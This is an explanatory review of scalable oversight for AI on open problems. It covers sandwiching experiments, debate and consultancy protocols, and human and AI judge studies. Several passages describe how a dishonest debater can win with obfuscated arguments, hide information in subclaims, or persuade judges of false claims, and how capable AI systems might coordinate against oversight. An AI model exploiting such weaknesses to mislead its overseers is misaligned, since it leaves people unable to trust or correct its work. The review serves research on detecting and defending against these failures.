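# Overseeing AI on problems where the overseer does not know the answer either

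## When neither the overseer nor the AI has a known answer

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work well enough to decide what to accept and what to send back. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI accurately on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. The extreme case is an open problem, a question whose answer nobody involved knows or can look up. Teachers face a similar difficulty when they let students investigate something the teacher has not worked out either, because they too must judge the work without an answer key.

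The mathematician David Harvey, of UNSW Sydney, was in this position in October 2026. On October 6, OpenAI had released a batch of AI-generated mathematical results, 372 by the count in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, including an algorithm for multiplying very large whole numbers. Few people were better placed than Harvey to judge it. In 2019 he and Joris van der Hoeven had found a way to multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n log n, described that year in the blog post *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019). With that method, doubling the length of the numbers slightly more than doubles the work, as Science News' *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers* explained. Most specialists thought the method could not be improved on, but OpenAI's algorithm improves on it by replacing log n with log n raised to a power very slightly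 below 1.

Two weeks later, Harvey wrote in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that he thought the new bound "plausible", though he had not checked most of the details. He reached this view after long discussions with a different AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, which helped him understand the method. OpenAI's staff could not have settled the question for him, since by his account most of them do not understand the papers they released.

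Running the algorithm would not have helped either. Aaronson puts the new exponent at 0.999..., with about a dozen nines. On numbers a trillion bits long, the old and new formulas differ by less than one part in a billion. The constant factors that such formulas leave out would far exceed that difference, so anyone who accepts the result has to rely on the argument for it.

What separates Harvey from someone marking an exam is who has the answer, and there are three possibilities:

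- **The overseer knows it.** A specialist or a teacher compares the work with the right answer and sees the mistakes.
- **Someone else knows it and withholds it.** In an experiment with a withheld key, the experimenters hold an answer key that the judge does not see. The judge works in ignorance, but the experimenters can count the judge's errors afterwards.
- **Nobody knows it.** On an open problem the judge may have good reasons for a verdict, but nobody can count the errors until someone settles the question by other means.

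The answer to an open problem can still be checked reliably. OpenAI's release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, as saying she couldn't read the paper without AI help. But the proof has a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had worked out with the company's model Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a readable text. That day, as Lean experts rushed to check the code, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that if they confirmed it, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood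 it.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it is supposed to express, so a person still has to judge whether they match even when the proof has a Lean certificate. A policy report or an interpretation of a laboratory result has no such certificate.

### Testing oversight with a withheld key

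Tasks that need scalable oversight are, by definition, hard for people to evaluate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this also makes it hard for them to verify that an oversight method has worked. The usual workaround is sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design.

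The researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than typical people but less capable than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliably correct work out of the model, using the oversight method being tested. They are not allowed to consult the specialists or read anything the specialists have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded, and the specialists then judge how well they did. If the method failed, the researchers revise it and repeat the process. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, across many tasks, with no specialist to correct it. People will need such a method once models outperform the best specialists.

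Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, using the answer keys from existing tests in place of specialists. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from academic and professional exams, and others concerned a story of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to consult. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The samples were small, with four people per task each answering 100 questions.

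Each task started with five people, but the researchers dropped one from each for doing too well unaided. On the exam questions, that person scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. The exclusion was fair because the design calls for non-experts, but it also shows how much the design depends on judges who know too little and an answer key that settles every question.

Later experiments mostly use one of two protocols. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The judge is usually a person or a weaker AI model without the knowledge to produce the answer. Debate also has a formal version in complexity theory. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

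Experimenters need an answer key at the start of these experiments, to ensure that one debater defends the truth or that the consultant defends a falsehood half the time. They need it again at the end to measure the judge's accuracy, which is why almost all oversight experiments use a withheld key.

Julian Michael, who has run several of these experiments, describes a common version in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters argue about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote from it, while the judge has not read it. Someone who has read the story serves as the expert. The judge really doesn't know the answer, but could find it by spending an hour reading the story.

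Michael cares about such results because they may extrapolate. If a protocol lifts a non-expert to the level of an expert, the same protocol may help an expert produce reliable answers beyond what any expert could reach alone. This seems a reasonable bet, but sandwiching experiments cannot test it, because their answer keys contain only what experts already know. Experimenters who hold the key to a story question can also guarantee that one debater is right, whereas on an open problem both may be wrong, which could matter a good deal. Michael lists choosing between two wrong answers when training a model with debate among the difficulties that the field has explored too little.

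### The same distinctions in teaching

When a teacher asks a child the time in front of a clock that both can see, the teacher already knows the answer. Mehan (1979), in *'What time is it, Denise?'*, called these known-information questions. They tend to produce a fixed pattern, which Nystrand and Gamoran (1990), in *Student Engagement*, take from Mehan: the teacher asks, a student responds, and the teacher evaluates the response. The teacher can evaluate quickly, usually with a "right" or "okay", because they knew the answer before asking.

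Nystrand and Gamoran contrast test questions of this kind with authentic questions. One teacher they recorded led a class through Homer with questions such as what the subject of the *Iliad* is, and had a particular answer in mind for each. Another was writing a student's plot summary on the board, lost track of a character and asked, "What's his name?" because she wanted to know. *Automatically Measuring Question Authenticity in Real-World Classrooms* (Kelly, Olney and colleagues, 2018) defines an authentic question as one whose answer the teacher has not determined in advance.

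In classroom research, "authentic question" mostly does not mean an open problem. Schaffalitzky (2022), in *What Makes Authentic Questions Authentic?*, found four meanings in the literature: a question that the teacher does not use as a test, one that seeks a piece of information, one that shows interest in what another person thinks, and one that concerns a deep puzzle whose answer nobody knows. Only the last resembles an open problem, and Schaffalitzky's examples of it are philosophical ("What is freedom?"), where it is unclear whether there is a fact to find. Much of the research therefore concerns a teacher who lacks something that a student or a text can supply, such as the name of a character the teacher has forgotten. That teacher's position is closer to that of the judge who has not read the story than to that of Harvey with the multiplication algorithm.

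Science educators sort lessons by how much the teacher decides, and Heather Banchi and Randy Bell published a four-level scale for this in 2008. In confirmation inquiry, students follow a set procedure to a result they already know. In structured inquiry, the teacher supplies the question and an outline of the procedure, and the students explain what they find. In guided inquiry, the teacher supplies only the question. In open inquiry, students choose the question and the method, and nobody fixes the result in advance. The scale measures students' freedom, so even in open inquiry the teacher may already know the answer, for example when students choose a question that any textbook answers.

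In problem-based learning, small groups work through a realistic problem with a tutor who guides instead of lecturing. Here too, whoever wrote the problem usually knows the answer, even when the tutor does not.

The closest classroom relative of an open problem is the research course, or CURE (course-based undergraduate research experience). Provost (2022), in *Increasing access for biochemistry research in undergraduate education*, gives the simplest definition: a course that includes research whose outcome neither the instructor nor the students know. In an ordinary inquiry laboratory, by contrast, the instructor knows the result and leaves the students to find it. The definition in wide use, which Auchincloss and colleagues published in 2014, has five features:

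- *Scientific practices:* students form hypotheses, design experiments and analyze data.
- *Discovery:* the result is new to the instructor as well as to the students.
- *Relevance:* the result matters to people outside the class.
- *Collaboration:* students work with one another and sometimes with other institutions.
- *Iteration:* students can fail, revise and repeat the experiment.

In Provost's own field, students in a network of such courses study malate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that is cheap to test and easy to purify. One human form of it has three variants, and biochemists know almost nothing about their reaction rates. When a student measures one of these rates, neither the student nor the instructor has a known value to compare it with. They can repeat the measurement, though, which Harvey could not do for the multiplication bound.

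### What the student learned and whether the answer is right

The large body of research on teaching mostly measures what students learned, while an overseer needs to know whether the answer is right. Provost reports that a course of this kind retained 98% of its students over three years, and that their critical thinking and interest in science rose. *Models of Classroom Assessment for Course-Based Research Experiences* gathered the grading practices of experienced research-course instructors and identified four aims: assessing laboratory work and scientific thinking, mastery of concepts and skills, scientific communication, and students' reflection on their own learning. It does not list the truth of the finding as a separate aim.

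Publication would be a rough outside check on the findings. Advocates often cite it as a benefit to instructors, but Wolfe and Steed (2023), in *Generating Publishable Data from Course-Based Undergraduate Research Experiences in Chemistry*, see less evidence that it commonly happens. None of this is a fault in the courses, because students can learn a great deal from an experiment that came out wrong, but an overseer who approves a wrong answer has failed.

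Precision and recall measure how well an overseer does that job. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts. A validator is any procedure that screens answers for errors without an answer key. If a validator accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then from 200 answers, half of them correct, it accepts 80 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Its recall is 80%, and its precision is 80 out of 90, or about 89%.

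Suppose the same validator now checks 200 answers to much harder questions, only 10 of which are correct. It accepts 8 of the correct answers and 19 of the 190 wrong ones. Recall is still 80%, but precision has fallen to 8 out of 27, about 30%, because there are far more wrong answers to let through, even though the validator is no worse than before. Experimenters who have an answer key often arrange for half the answers to be right, and precision measured that way will look too good for questions that AI systems usually get wrong.

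Stricter screening raises precision but lowers recall. Zhang and colleagues show this trade-off for a person who questions an AI about its claim one check at a time. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. On open problems, recall takes more work to estimate than precision. Specialists can estimate precision by working through the few answers that a validator accepted, as they can with UQ, a collection of unsolved questions. To estimate recall, they would also have to find the correct answers among those it rejected.

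## What theory says about checking an answer you could not find yourself

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Take a logical formula made of statements that can each be true or false: (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C). Satisfying it means choosing values that make every bracket true. Making A and C true and B false works, and a reader can confirm this in seconds without knowing how the solution was found. With 300 statements there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no known method is fast on every such formula. Checking a proposed solution still takes only one pass through the brackets.

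The overseer can check a solution like this without being able to find it, and without knowing whether the AI understood what it was doing or made a lucky guess. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof of this kind. A "no" does not in general have a comparably short proof, so if an AI reports that no combination satisfies the formula, the overseer needs some other reason to believe it.

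### When one person can convince a group

Psychologists arrived at a similar idea by studying groups. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer members need to have it before the whole group adopts it. On mathematical problems, one correct member is often enough. On matters of taste it usually takes a majority. They gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

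- The group agrees on a system for working on the problem, such as arithmetic.
- The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- The members without the answer know the system well enough to recognize the right answer when someone proposes it.
- The member with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

An overseer has to be able to recognize the answer, and an AI has to be able and motivated to demonstrate it. Researchers know less about demonstration than the theory suggests, even among people. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, cautioned that few studies had observed groups at work, so it was unclear how far members with the correct solution actually demonstrate it. A group might also adopt a right answer because the person offering it sounds confident, which would be a poor model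 for overseeing AI.

### Debate as a game

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, partly to demonstrate answers that have no short proof. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win in a board game within 50 moves. Nobody could write out White's reply to every possible move by Black. But two AI systems can debate the claim by playing the game, one defending it as White and the other attacking it as Black. The judge only needs to know the rules well enough to see who won. If both sides play perfectly, White wins within 50 moves exactly when the claim is true.

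Complexity theory makes this precise by sorting problems according to the resources needed to solve them. P, which stands for what the judge can do alone, contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than that, however many steps it takes. Deciding whether a player has a forced win in a game of limited length, on a board of any size, is a problem in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues explain in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the problems a judge limited to P can settle by debate are exactly those in PSPACE. Theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than P.

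The judge does not have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the fewest bits of the transcript they must inspect to decide correctly, and that number is very small even for complex questions.

A long calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose an AI claims that 1,000 invoice lines, each a quantity times a price, add up to a certain total, and the total is wrong because one line is wrong. The judge has no time to redo the sum, so two AI systems debate it:

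1. The first debater gives ten subtotals of 100 lines each, and the judge confirms that they add up to the claimed total. Since the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The opponent names the one it disputes.
2. The first debater splits the disputed subtotal into ten smaller ones, each covering 10 lines. The opponent names one again.
3. The first debater lists the 10 lines in it. The opponent names one, and the judge multiplies it out.

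After three rounds, the judge has added ten numbers three times and checked a single line. A million lines would take only six rounds. But this works only if the opponent can tell which subtotal is wrong. The 2018 result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the error.

### Obfuscated arguments

Now suppose both debaters know that the total is wrong, perhaps because the bank received a different amount, but neither knows where the error is or has time to check more than a few lines. If the opponent challenges at random, it has a one-in-ten chance in each round of picking the subtotal that contains the error, so it reaches the faulty line in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge checks a correct line and rules in favor of the wrong total.

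Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) retells her example about prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. To win, the opponent has to name an interval that contains a factor, then a smaller interval within it, and so on. This amounts to factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. With 1,000 invoice lines the opponent could repeat the debate until it got lucky, but here there are far too many possible factors for that to work.

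The debater in this example is dishonest, but it does not need to know where its error is. Researchers often make long arguments containing mistakes that nobody has spotted, so on open problems we should expect something like obfuscation even from an AI that is trying to be right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the problem also arose naturally in Barnes's empirical work. There is little evidence on how common it is. In an online comment, Irving wrote that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect it.

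### Repairing the debate game

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a first repair called doubly-efficient debate. The first debater has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so the opponent only has to find a bad step in a finished text. The researchers proved that an honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power, while the judge rules on only a few steps. The guarantee covers only questions with a complete argument that is short enough to write out. Such an argument is easy to write for the invoices, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large piece of software, the first debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

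Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, gives the opponent an easier job: estimating how likely each part is to be wrong, rather than finding the error. The first debater then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. With the invoices, an opponent that has no idea where the error is can give each of the ten subtotals a 10% chance of being wrong. If the first debater has no idea either, it will probably pick a correct subtotal, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. In the next round the estimate is off by about 0.01, and then by 0.001. The first debater's reward is proportional to this gap, so when neither side can find the flaw, the first debater earns almost nothing and the opponent wins.

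Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each kind of claim:

- **Correct claims:** An honest first debater can win if it meets two conditions. It must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that the debate might reach, which they call A-provability. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion.
- **Incorrect claims:** The opponent can win on average over many questions, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated.

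The opponent's strategy needs more computation than the first debater's, and the extra amount rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, one factor in the formula is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good enough opponent exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a hard question. Training would have to find such an opponent some other way.

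Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with medical studies. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without overturning the majority. The invoice total is much more fragile, because a single bad line makes it wrong. Mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

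The debate protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires the first debater's argument to be stable. The opponent wins immediately if it can show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it uses a random draw to pick a subclaim to challenge. Suppose the first debater argues that most papers in a field support some conclusion because two thirds of them do. If most papers don't support it, at least a quarter of those counted as support were misreported. The opponent can therefore draw one of them at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false subclaim, however many papers there are. If the first debater says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, one misreported paper is enough to change the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The first debater loses under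 this protocol because that argument is too sensitive to error.

The difference is large when arguments have several layers. With a one-in-four chance per round, the opponent catches a lie in about one of every 64 three-round debates. If each layer instead had 99 subclaims, only one of them false, an opponent challenging at random would catch the lie in about one of every 970,000 debates.

This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It protects the judge on every question rather than on average, and the opponent can use the same honest strategy whatever the first debater does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. If the best way to break down a question is as fragile as the invoice total, changing the rules of debate won't help.

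A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge, if the answer would stay the same even when a small number of human judgments were wrong.

### Questioning a single AI

Most people who check AI work question one model rather than stage a debate. Zhang and colleagues worked out when such questioning justifies accepting a claim. The reviewer accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails or time runs out. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, whatever the AI replies. Asking the AI to explain itself can help the reviewer decide what to check next, but does not count as evidence.

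One of their examples is a conference schedule that the AI says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements. If it has a conflict, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing it. Getting the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5% takes 59 random checks, almost three times as many as checking the whole list. An organizer checking the schedule is in the same position as the debater looking for one bad invoice line.

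Some tasks allow much better checks. Freivalds' test checks a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. If even one entry in the claimed product is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time. Running the test five times, with a new random list each time, reduces the risk of accepting a wrong product to about 3%.

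True claims are also more likely to pass when there are fewer checks. If each check carries a 2% chance that the AI answers badly or the reviewer makes a mistake, a true claim has about a 90% chance of passing five checks, but only about a 30% chance of passing 59. The reviewer therefore needs checks that are likely to expose an error and easy to carry out. Zhang and colleagues leave these checks to be found separately for each application, and their theory covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

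### When the AI does not know the answer either

The protection against false claims depends less on what the AI knows than the guarantee for true claims does. The methods differ in what they require for each:

| Method | For a false claim to fail | For a true claim to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | The opponent can find the error | The first debater can answer every challenge |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent can find a bad step in a complete written argument | The first debater can write that argument |
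| Prover-estimator debate | The opponent can estimate where errors are likely | The first debater can answer every subclaim, and the argument is stable |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | The opponent draws subclaims at random as prescribed | The first debater can answer every subclaim, and the argument is stable |
| Questioning a single AI | The reviewer has checks with a known chance of exposing an error | The AI can supply the details that the reviewer asks for |

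In the newer debate protocols, the opponent does not need to know the answer or where the error is, which is encouraging for open problems. But an AI that has guessed the right answer and can't defend the details will lose, just as it would if it were wrong. A rejection is therefore only weak evidence that the claim is false. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions also leave out correct answers that no one in the group can demonstrate.

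Irving argues that A-provability must remain a requirement. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem algebraically so that there is always plenty of independent evidence about the answer, which would make any argument stable. But presumably no debater could answer the rewritten subclaims.

The debate theorems also depend on the judge. As Zhang and colleagues note, formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. This is reasonable for a line of arithmetic, but the judge could easily be wrong about a subclaim such as "this paper is sound".

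An AI that starts out ignorant might still learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues study this case because they think AI's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from raw computing power. Their debaters do not know exactly how the judge decides and never see the true answers. They receive only a verdict after each debate.

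One example has a single question with two possible answers, and the usual scoring penalizes the opponent for every debate it loses. Every opponent loses to an irrefutable argument, so in the worst case an opponent that always agrees with the first debater scores as well as any other. One time in four, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and an argument that the opponent could have refuted. The opponent agrees, the judge approves, and both debaters repeat the mistake forever. Penalizing the opponent only for debates it could have won fixes this example. In another example, opposing debaters can still get half the answers wrong under this scoring, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

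Errors by the judge do more damage than one might expect. Suppose that with a perfect judge the debaters would make at most M mistakes before learning the right answers. Lechner and colleagues show that for some sets of questions, each wrong verdict can add a number of mistakes proportional to M. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, the learner's error rate eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels, but with debate it may never do so. This is a serious concern for open problems, where we should expect judges to be wrong more often.

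### Irving and Yudkowsky on whether this can work

In August 2026 Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of the debate on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky began by saying that he expects superalignment to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Superalignment means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to act as people intend. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky's prediction.

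In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explained why he distrusts this kind of oversight. He argued that people cannot foresee all the consequences of a plan made by an AI much smarter than they are, so they cannot check that the plan is safe before carrying it out. He also argued that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate.

Irving's research offers a partial answer to the objection about checking. In a debate, the judge needs to understand only a small disputed part of the plan, and in prover-estimator debate, an argument whose flaw nobody can find will lose on average. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, acknowledge that a full safety case based on debate still has many holes, such as systematic errors in human judgment and debaters that hide information in their subclaims. Irving does not think there is plenty of time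 to fix this, and he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that the right time to slow AI down would be now.

The theorems do not answer Yudkowsky's point about coordination. They show that honesty wins if both debaters are trying to win, but training would have to produce debaters that try to win. The example from Lechner and colleagues, in which the opponent always agrees, shows that training can fail to do this even when neither debater intends to collude.

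The objection about checking depends on whether the questions that matter most can be broken down into stable arguments whose parts people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that scientific questions, which rest on much noisy evidence, may break down this way, but they describe this as an optimistic hope. It is less clear whether a plan can be broken down this way when its safety depends on every step being right.

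## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI arguments

The theorems about debate take the judge's verdicts as given, so experiments are needed to find out how accurate those verdicts are. The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people short arguments for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The arguments did not make people more accurate, whether they read one round or two.

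Debate did better once the debaters could read something that the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave only the debaters a source text, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Judges were also more accurate with skilled human debaters than with weak AI ones. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that some of that accuracy may have come from mistakes by the dishonest debaters.

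Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the text from the judges but used AI debaters. Stronger debaters made weaker judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. But stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often and the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

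In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on tasks with no text hidden from the judge, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were AI models, usually weaker than the debaters. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

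A good deal of the early success probably came from debaters having text that the judge could not see. A debater who is right can quote the passage that settles the question, and the judge only has to read it. This is useful, but it is closer to looking up the answer for the judge than to helping the judge reason.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran an experiment with 507 people that did not use a hidden text. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of claims, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair.

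One pair of claims concerned American policy on supersonic passenger planes in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. The false claim was that it paid for exploratory research and moved on after concluding that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debater defending the true claim pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

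Participants first said which claim they believed and how confident they were. Then they read one debate or questioned one consultant, and answered again. They had to do this without looking anything up. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.25% | 48.75% |
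| Debate, then the same claim (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related claim (89 people) | 50.56% | 58.43% |
| Majority vote of three judges (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who judged the same claim before and after a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). Under consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after a debate.

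But 57.6% is not much higher than the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the experiment shows that judges improved, but not that they ended up better than guessing. Judges who began with the false general belief went from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate.

The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the two groups started ten points apart. On final scores alone, debate leads by about nine points, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four if the protocols were equally good.

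Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learn something general from a debate. Some participants read about one claim and then judged another on the same topic, such as what kind of supersonic flight had an accident in 2000. Their accuracy was 50.56% on claims judged before the reading and 58.43% on claims judged after it. The plausible range for the final score is 49% to 67%, and its p-value is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, since both debate groups finished with nearly the same accuracy. But that comparison is uncertain by around 14 points in each direction, so it does not establish transfer.

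After reading a debate, people were more often correct when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of their post-debate judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. An overseer could gain precision by acting only on these high-confidence judgments, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

The answer key is also a weakness, because Carro and colleagues wrote the claims from reliable sources but did not have specialists verify them. For example, the key lists as true the claim that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but a participant who disagreed might have a stricter definition of an organ.

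### Panels of judges

The best scores in the table come from simulated group votes. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had already judged a debate, grouped them in threes who had read the same one, and calculated what each group would have decided. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority, two fewer of the 72 groups got the right answer.

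A majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges make independent errors, the majority is right about 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. A panel is therefore worse than a single judge on questions that most people get wrong. Without an answer key, an overseer may not know which questions those are.

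Carro and colleagues found no clear improvement in accuracy when participants discussed the debate with each other or talked with the AI models. Small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although students can gain from discussing a question with their classmates. In another condition, each participant talked with two AI models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

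Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold a true general belief and others a false one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven, minority copies with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to a correct answer only 9% of the time.

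Panels of seven judges that mixed different models did improve with discussion, from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so it is hard to say what caused the gain. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any of the rules they tried.

### AI models as judges

Training a model with debate would require a very large number of verdicts, and AI judges are much cheaper than people. Carro and colleagues tested eight AI judges on the same claims. Most of the larger models already contained the relevant facts, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing.

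Instructing the models to hold a general belief, true or false, put their starting accuracy near 50%, which left them more room to improve. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and accuracy among its copies with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a wrong answer may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective rather than failing to recognize the better argument.

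Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information they lack, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This fits the hidden-text experiments. It also fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, in which debate seemed to work best with a moderate gap between judge and debaters.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the strength of both the judge and the debaters. Stronger judges were right more often, while stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's success. They found this promising because a good judge might withstand very persuasive debaters. But they kept the difficulty of the questions fixed, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers already.

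### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 experiment had no firm views on the questions, because these were about a text they had never seen. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which many people already have firm views, COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 skeptics. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant, with sources to cite.

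Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both the mainstream group and the skeptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised the skeptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate had no clear advantage over consultancy for the skeptics.

A lone consultant often changed judges' minds, and did so more often when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Judges who were wrong changed sides in 75% of cases when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who were right changed sides in 51% of cases when the consultant argued for the falsehood.

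Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

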